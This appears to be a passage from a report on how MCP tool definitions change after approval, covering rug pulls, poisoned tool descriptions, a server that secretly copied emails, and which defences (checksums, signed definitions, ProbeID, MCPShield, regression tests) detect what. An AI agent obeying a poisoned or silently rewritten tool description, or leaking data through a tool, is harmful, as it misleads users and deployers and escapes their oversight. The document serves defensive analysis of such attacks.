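The success score was the same with the original tools, so a team that checked only whether its agent finished its tasks wouldn't have noticed the wrong data. ProbeID refused none of the original tools in 269 checks. The test had only sixteen tasks, but the number that received wrong data was the same in all three runs of each arrangement.

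The remaining wrong data came from two tools. One works with data created by earlier calls, and the test calls referred to data that didn't exist. The other accepts such limited input that ProbeID could generate only seven different test calls. Both altered tools gave the expected answer to every test call, so repeating the calls more often wouldn't have helped.

ProbeID also can't detect a leak that leaves the response unchanged. The `postmark-mcp` server could send its hidden copy of an email and still report success. Testing an email tool means sending email, so test calls are safe only for tools that read data or run in an isolated test system. The stored answers have to come from a version that isn't malicious, and a full check of 512 calls can take minutes on a slow remote tool.

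*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes trial calls before an agent uses a tool. It then runs the server in isolation and records what the server does, such as which files it changes. In principle this could reveal a leak that ProbeID would miss, but it works only if the team runs the server itself. Across six language models, MCPShield stopped between 78.5% and 97.5% of rug pulls on average, while undefended agents stopped none.

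### Testing an update before accepting it

Ordinary regression tests, which rerun known cases to see whether a change has broken anything, can also detect some changes in tools. tianpan.co's *Tool Behavior Drift* (2026) recommends choosing 10 to 50 inputs for each tool whose correct outputs are known and stable, running them on a schedule, and investigating when the results differ by more than their normal variation. An earlier post from tianpan.co (2026) describes a simpler test that makes a harmless fixed call and compares the field names and types in the response with those in the tool's definition.

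The shop could set up a test account with one shipped lamp. An empty result would show that the tool now skips shipped orders, and two lamps would show that the platform now records each parcel separately. The account has to stay fixed, because a real customer's order list changes with every purchase.

These tests cover the tool but not the agent. To learn how the sentence about start dates affects the agent, the shop has to run the agent on sample conversations, first with the old text and then with the new. If the new sentence causes a needless question in one conversation out of ten, a test of ten conversations has a 35% chance of missing it. Thirty conversations reduce that to about 4% (0.9³⁰). A poisoned description could be much harder to find this way, since its author can write it to affect only rare requests.

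A team that runs its own server can test a new release on a separate machine while its customers keep using the old one. With a vendor's hosted server, the team can hold back the new tool description, but the new code is already answering calls. Unless the vendor offers a test version in advance, the team's tests can only help it notice a problem sooner.

### Which changes each safeguard catches

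| Safeguard | Description changes | Schema changes | Behaviour changes | Owner or host changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendoring | Keeps the old text | Keeps the old schema, but calls may fail | Misses it | Misses a new owner at the same address |
| Checksum of the definition | Flags it | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it unless the definition changes too |
| Pinning the package and host | Local servers only | Local servers only | Local servers only; misses changes in outside services | Flags a new host, but not a new owner |
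| Signed definitions (ETDI) | Asks for approval | Asks for approval | Misses it unless the declared API contract changes | Flags a different signing key |
| SchemaCaps | Accepts it | Asks if the agent gains options | Misses it | Flags a changed start-up command or server name |
| ProbeID | Misses it | Only if test responses change | Catches it if the test calls reach it | Only if test responses change |
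| Regression tests of tool and agent | Catches it if test results change | Catches it if test results change | Catches it if test results change | Only if test results change |

The last column shows the largest gap. If the shop's vendor sells its business, the buyer may get the web address, the signing key and the right to publish the package. Every technical check would still pass until the new owner changed something else, so the shop would have to learn of the sale from a notice or the news.

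For a hosted server like the vendor's, saved copies of the tool definitions, regular comparison with the live list and a test account would together be enough for most ordinary maintenance. These measures would not reveal that the server was secretly passing customers' data to someone else. Sending the server less data and restricting its credentials would limit that harm even if nobody detected the leak.

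### What clients do now

Ameur and colleagues checked eight clients, toolkits and scanners on 30 September 2026 to find out what happens when an approved tool's schema widens. They ran four against a test server, read the source code of one and relied on documentation for the other three.

| Product | Response to a wider schema |
|---|---|
| Official TypeScript and Python toolkits | Send calls that use the new options without asking |
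| Vercel AI SDK | The same by default; flags the change if developers turn on its check |
| Visual Studio Code | Keeps the approval, which is tied to the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Refreshes the tool list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Undetermined |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Gives no warning, because it compared descriptions only |

None of the six whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked the user to approve the tool again. The makers of mcp-scan have since removed even its comparison of descriptions.

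The survey left out ChatGPT, which is stricter in company workspaces. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of a server's tools and inputs once an administrator approves them. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. Administrators can see how an existing tool has changed, and new tools are off by default.

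Like Vercel's copies, these snapshots can become outdated. OpenAI warns that calls can fail if the live server no longer matches the snapshot, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that an update needs review. In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed complained that, from a user's perspective, the app "simply stops working". Administrators therefore have to check for updates regularly or wait for someone to report a fault.

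ChatGPT's public plugins follow different rules. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* says that OpenAI periodically scans each server and compares its tools with the published definitions. If a tool has changed, OpenAI keeps the old definition until the new one passes automated checks, then replaces it without asking the plugin's users. A deleted tool disappears at the next scan. To move a plugin to a different host, developers must submit it as a new plugin. Calls always go to the live server, though, and OpenAI tells developers to keep that server compatible with the old definition until the new one has passed.

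This arrangement might stop a poisoned description. But the vendor's sentence about start dates could well pass OpenAI's checks, because it does no obvious harm and OpenAI can't know that the shop has told its own agent not to ask for such details.

By default, AWS's gateway for agents updates its tool catalogue only when somebody creates, changes or synchronises a connection. Teams can also supply a fixed tool schema for a connection, and AWS's *SynchronizeGatewayTargets* states that the gateway won't synchronise that connection until they remove the schema.

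Some clients freeze definitions by accident. A Cursor user reports in *Feature Request* that the editor often kept showing old tool definitions after the user changed the server, even after a reload. This made it hard to know which version the agent was using. Such a cache gives little protection, because nobody has approved the old text or decides when the new text replaces it.

### Approval fatigue

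Approval helps only if somebody reads the request, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading. Ameur and colleagues didn't test their rule with users, and they concede that even 645 requests in 21 months "still invite rubber-stamping".

Developers of agent software have been reducing the number of approval requests, mainly those about individual calls. GitLab's planned *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* would store users' decisions so that they no longer have to approve the same tools in each session. In the feature request *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a Cursor user describes having to choose between approving every call and allowing a tool permanently, and asks for an approval that lasts for one chat. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether apps ask every time, before any change or only before important changes.

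Claude Code goes further with its auto mode, in which a classifier makes most permission decisions instead of the user, as Anthropic explains. Sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans now start in this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Asking users to approve fewer tool calls may be sensible, since nobody can carefully review dozens of them in one conversation. But changes to tool definitions then matter more. If a user has permanently allowed a tool by name, and that permission survives a new schema, a person might never look at the tool again.

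Requests about changed definitions are also easier to direct to the right person. The shop's customers can't judge a new argument on `search_orders`, but a developer at the shop can compare the two versions, run the tests and decide once for everyone. In Visual Studio Code, the division between users and developers can be less clear, because a project's files can include settings for tool servers, and if a user trusts the project, the editor trusts those settings too. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises users to review the settings, including changes made by other people, before trusting the project.

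### Fixes that arrive late

Holding back harmful updates also delays useful ones. *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an earlier, stricter rule for OpenAI's public directory that locked the names, signatures and descriptions of published tools until the developer submitted the app for another review. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, one developer reported waiting about two weeks for approval. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, another hesitated to work on small improvements if approval might take 90 days.

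Those delays affected honest developers, and a slow review can discourage them from making fixes. The automated checks OpenAI now uses should let good descriptions through sooner, but they also mean that a plugin's text can once again change without its users doing anything.

A deploying team faces the same choice on a smaller scale, and which updates it misses depends on what it has frozen. If the shop keeps its own copy of the tool definitions and uses a hosted server, it receives the provider's code fixes at once but not any improved descriptions. If it pins a local server's package, it receives neither.

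Some fixes, like those to the reference Git server and DBHub, don't show up in a comparison of definitions. A team that has pinned a package therefore has to follow release notes and security advisories to learn that it needs a newer version.

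## Who is responsible when a tool changes

A team can follow release notes only if the server's owner writes them. The MCP specification doesn't require owners to write them, or to tell anyone when they reword a tool's description. In practice, the deploying team is mostly responsible for noticing changes.

### Obligations and advice in the specification

The specification marks its rules with capital letters. MUST is a requirement, SHOULD is a recommendation that a developer can set aside for a good reason, and MAY is a free choice. According to Model Context Protocol's overview, the words have this force only in capitals. The chapters on tools and caching contain most of the rules that bear on a changed tool:

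| Subject | Server owner | Client or agent application |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the tools | MAY change them over time | No duty to compare new definitions with old ones |
| Announcing a change | SHOULD notify subscribed clients, if the server offers notices | Free to subscribe or not |
| Freshness of the list | MUST give a time, but MAY change the list sooner | SHOULD fetch an expired list again when it next needs it |
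| Annotations | Optional | MUST treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted |
| Consent to calls | No duty | SHOULD ask before sensitive operations and show the arguments |
| Security of calls | MUST check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | SHOULD check results and log tool use |
| Version of a tool | No duty | No duty |

A vendor could rewrite `search_orders` every day, and a client could pass each new version to the model without anyone reading it, and both would still comply with the specification.

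The overview sounds stricter about consent. It says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the "must" is in lower case, so this is a principle and not a formal requirement. The previous revision of Model Context Protocol used the same wording. The overview also says that the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

Even as a principle, this works better for a desktop assistant than for an agent like the furniture shop's, because the shop's customers can't judge a call to the order search.

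Annotations are labels an owner puts on a tool, for example to declare that it only reads data. The rule on annotations depends on which servers a client trusts. Model Context Protocol (2026) noted in March that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. These clients therefore treat a user who installs a server in January as also trusting whatever its owner writes in June.

A client can ignore a tool's read-only label and ask for confirmation anyway. An untrusted description is harder to handle, because if the client withholds it, the model may lack information about what the tool is for.

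The MCP specification requires servers to check inputs and control access, but it has almost no binding security requirements for changes to a tool's text. Mohiuddin therefore overstates the gap in a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, by writing that the specification "does not include normative security requirements".

### Notice for protocol features, but not for tools

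The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project does give notice when it retires parts of the protocol itself. Under a policy it adopted in 2026, anyone who proposes to deprecate a feature must explain how developers can migrate or state that they don't need to. Any replacement named in the proposal must be available when the deprecation takes effect. The feature then stays for at least twelve months, and the best-supported official toolkits must mark it as deprecated in their code. Even if a feature creates an active security risk, the project must allow ninety days before removing it.

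The project's maintainers had learned from earlier abrupt changes. In March 2025 they added a way to send several requests in one batch, and in June they removed it without a deprecation period.

MCP's deprecation policy covers only the core specification, so a server owner can delete a tool overnight. Lane (2026) argues in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that this leaves out the layer agents depend on most. Lane, who writes the API Evangelist blog, catalogued 61,097 MCP tools and found that 58,937 had a prose description, which the owner can reword without notice.

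Lane also examined the official registry to see how owners behave. There, 96.9% of version numbers followed the recommended format, although nothing enforces it. But only about 1.5% of servers ever used the registry's deprecation status, and of 369 code repositories for companies' own MCP servers, only one mentioned a shutdown date in its introductory file. Lane concludes that owners follow the guidance they have, but that it doesn't cover the tools.

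The count of shutdown dates is weak evidence, because an owner may announce a shutdown by email or in release notes, and many servers aren't being shut down. The gap in the registry is clearer evidence. An owner can mark a whole server as deprecated and add a note, but can't deprecate a single tool, and the registry has no field for an end date or a replacement.

### Who controls the protocol

Anthropic no longer owns MCP, having donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. At the time, the foundation's highest tier of members consisted of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation's board decides on budgets, membership and new projects. MCP's maintainers keep "full autonomy over their technical direction" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic also promised in *Donating the Model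 Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that the way the project governs itself would not change.

Model Context Protocol's governance rules give technical power over the specification to individuals, not companies. Core Maintainers steer the specification. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove them and can veto any decision. The two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. Delimarsky joined Soria Parra in the role in April, when Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced that Clare Liguori of AWS had become a Core Maintainer. Microsoft and OpenAI employees are also Core Maintainers.

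Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and both two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and LF Projects, the project's legal parent, must approve them. Two employees of one company make the final decisions on the protocol's technical content, although no single company owns the protocol.

None of this gives the foundation control over the text servers send. Its maintainers can't edit the description of `search_orders` or order the vendor to restore the old one. They could change what counts as compliant, for instance by requiring a version number on every tool, but that would take a formal proposal with a sponsor and, for most changes to how the protocol behaves, a conformance test. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidelines, a proposal is closed if it finds no sponsor within 180 days, though its supporters can revive it later.

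At the end of November, no title in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals was about tool versions or notice of changed descriptions. The maintainers don't expect the protocol to do everything. At the Agentic AI Foundation's roundtable in April, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges", and the panel pointed to gateways, registries and identity controls around the protocol.

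### What registries and directories check

The official registry's rules on names and versions identify each entry, but they can't cover the tool definitions that the model reads. The registry doesn't store those definitions, so it can't review changes to them.

OpenAI uses automated checks to review changed tool definitions in its public plugin directory. In ChatGPT company workspaces, the customer's administrator is responsible for reviewing changes.

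Microsoft has planned its own rules for a registry of MCP servers on Windows. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* lists signed code, a verified package identity, declared privileges, security testing before a server can join, and restrictions on silent changes to tool definitions. Signed code would also let Microsoft revoke a server. Stanley was describing plans, so the list doesn't show how strictly Microsoft applies the rules.

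A directory's rules protect only people who connect through it. The furniture shop connects directly to its vendor's web address, so the vendor's new description would reach the shop's prompt even if a directory rejected it. Removing a server from a directory doesn't shut the server down.

### Proposed duties for server owners

A reader, Nathan Booker, asked Lane whether owners can change tools faster when the user is an agent, since a model can adapt as a person adapts to a redesigned website. Lane partly agrees. A model will cope when a field is renamed from `qty` to `quantity`, which would break an ordinary program. But when a tool's price, permissions or meaning changes, a person complains, whereas an agent may retry or quietly stop delivering a result that somebody needs.

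Lane therefore wants owners to give the same notice when a description changes as when a schema changes. They should also number the versions of their tool list separately from those of the API behind it, because a description can change while the API stays the same. When they remove a tool, they should publish the removal date in a form software can read.

Some rewordings, like those that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested, have almost no effect, so Lane overstates the case in writing that a rewritten sentence changes the behaviour of every agent that uses the tool. But an owner can't easily tell a harmless rewording from one like the remark about station codes, which sent agents looking for the wrong trains.

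Kraishan would have the registry do more of the work. The registry would store each version of the tool definitions and publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, so that clients could alert their users. It would also treat a move to a different host as a breaking release that needs the users' consent.

Storing definitions in the registry would help most with software that a team downloads. A hosted server can send text that differs from what its owner registered, so someone would still have to compare the two. A single registered list might also not match what a particular customer receives, since the tools can depend on the caller's permissions.

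MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a proposal from a company that operates an MCP server, sorts changes by how much they disturb the user. The model adapts to the smallest ones without mentioning them. If the owner adds tools or arguments and old calls still work, the model suggests reconnecting at a convenient moment. If old calls would break, it stops and asks the user to reconnect. The vendor's sentence about start dates adds no argument and breaks no call, so the model would probably adapt to it without telling the user.

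MCProspero also addresses the opposite problem, in which the tool is current but the agent's system prompt dates from when the agent was created. The proposal refers to two earlier proposals to the MCP project, SEP-1575 and SEP-1766, neither of which is in the index of accepted and final proposals.

### The case against such duties

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, Sam Partee of Arcade reports that rewriting tool descriptions, without changing the tools' names or code, cut errors about tenfold in the company's nightly tests. Partee advises developers to keep revising descriptions as they would code. Arcade sells tool infrastructure and the account gives no starting error rate, but experiments by Hasan and colleagues also found that fuller descriptions helped agents.

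A waiting period would delay such improvements. Suppose a better description would reduce errors from 10% to 1% on a server that handles 1,000 calls a day. Fourteen days' notice would then cost

1,000 × (0.10 − 0.01) × 14 = 1,260 failed calls.

The delay would be worse for a security fix, and an owner who had to announce the fix in advance might also tell attackers where to look.

Requiring notice would also burden small maintainers. A volunteer whose server doesn't require a login may have no way to contact its users, and might stop if publishing brought legal or contractual duties.

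These objections apply much more to advance notice than to a public record of changes. Software can compare two tool lists and publish the differences when the new list goes live, which takes almost no work and doesn't delay a fix. Such a record would have let the shop find the new sentence on the day it arrived, but wouldn't have given the shop time to test it.

Notices would also go unread if there were too many of them, as approval requests do. Lane's proposal would work better if owners gave advance notice only of removals and new instructions to the model, and logged all other changes.

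### What the law and official guidance cover

The European Union's AI Act is the AI law that deals most directly with suppliers of tools. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and any outside company that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

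Article 25 doesn't mention changes to a tool's description, so a provider that wants notice of them has to write that into the agreement. The article also exempts suppliers who make their tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence, which would cover many MCP servers that teams download and run themselves.

Under Article 25, an outside company can also become the legal provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. A sentence that a vendor adds to its tool could conceivably have that effect, but the Act doesn't specify how the definition applies when vendors rewrite their own tools.

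Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, to follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Close monitoring might reveal the effects of a changed tool, but the article doesn't require anyone to track tool definitions. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

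The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so companies need to check the Act's current text for the date that applies. The furniture shop has fewer duties, because answering questions about orders isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it serves customers in the EU, it must still make clear to them that they are talking to an AI.

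The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to monitor risks from third-party resources regularly and to document their controls. This leaves the deploying team to notice when a tool changes, but the framework is voluntary and dates from January 2023, before MCP existed. NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Industry guidance is also voluntary, including *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*, which the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) approved in January 2026.

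### Forty extra lamps

Suppose the vendor adds its sentence about start dates on a Friday, and the shop's agent is allowed to re-enter orders that seem to be missing. Customers who can't remember when they ordered guess a date. If the guess is later than the actual order date, the search returns nothing, and the agent treats the order as missing and places it again. By Monday, the agent has placed duplicate lamp orders for forty customers.

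| Rule or proposal | Who had to notice the new sentence |
|---|---|
| MCP specification | Nobody; at most, the vendor's server should have sent a notice without the new text |
| MCP deprecation policy | Nobody; it covers only features of the protocol |
| Official registry | Nobody; it holds no tool definitions |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | OpenAI, but only for plugins in the directory |
| Lane's proposal | The vendor, before making the change |
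| Kraishan's proposal | The shop, after an alert from its client, if the vendor had registered the new text |
| EU AI Act | Nobody; the shop's agent isn't a high-risk system |
| NIST's framework | The shop, if it has chosen to follow the framework |

The customers will nevertheless hold the shop responsible, and a court probably would too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. The tribunal decides small claims, its rulings don't bind other courts, and the case didn't involve text from an outside supplier. But a customer billed for a second lamp has a contract with the shop and has probably never heard of the vendor.

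The shop's contract with the vendor determines whether it can recover its costs. The vendor can point out that its server worked as described and that the shop gave the agent permission to place orders. The shop would have a stronger case if the contract required the vendor to send customers the new wording a week before any change other than a security fix. A paying customer may be able to negotiate such a clause, but a team that uses a volunteer's free server usually can't and has to compare the old and new definitions itself.
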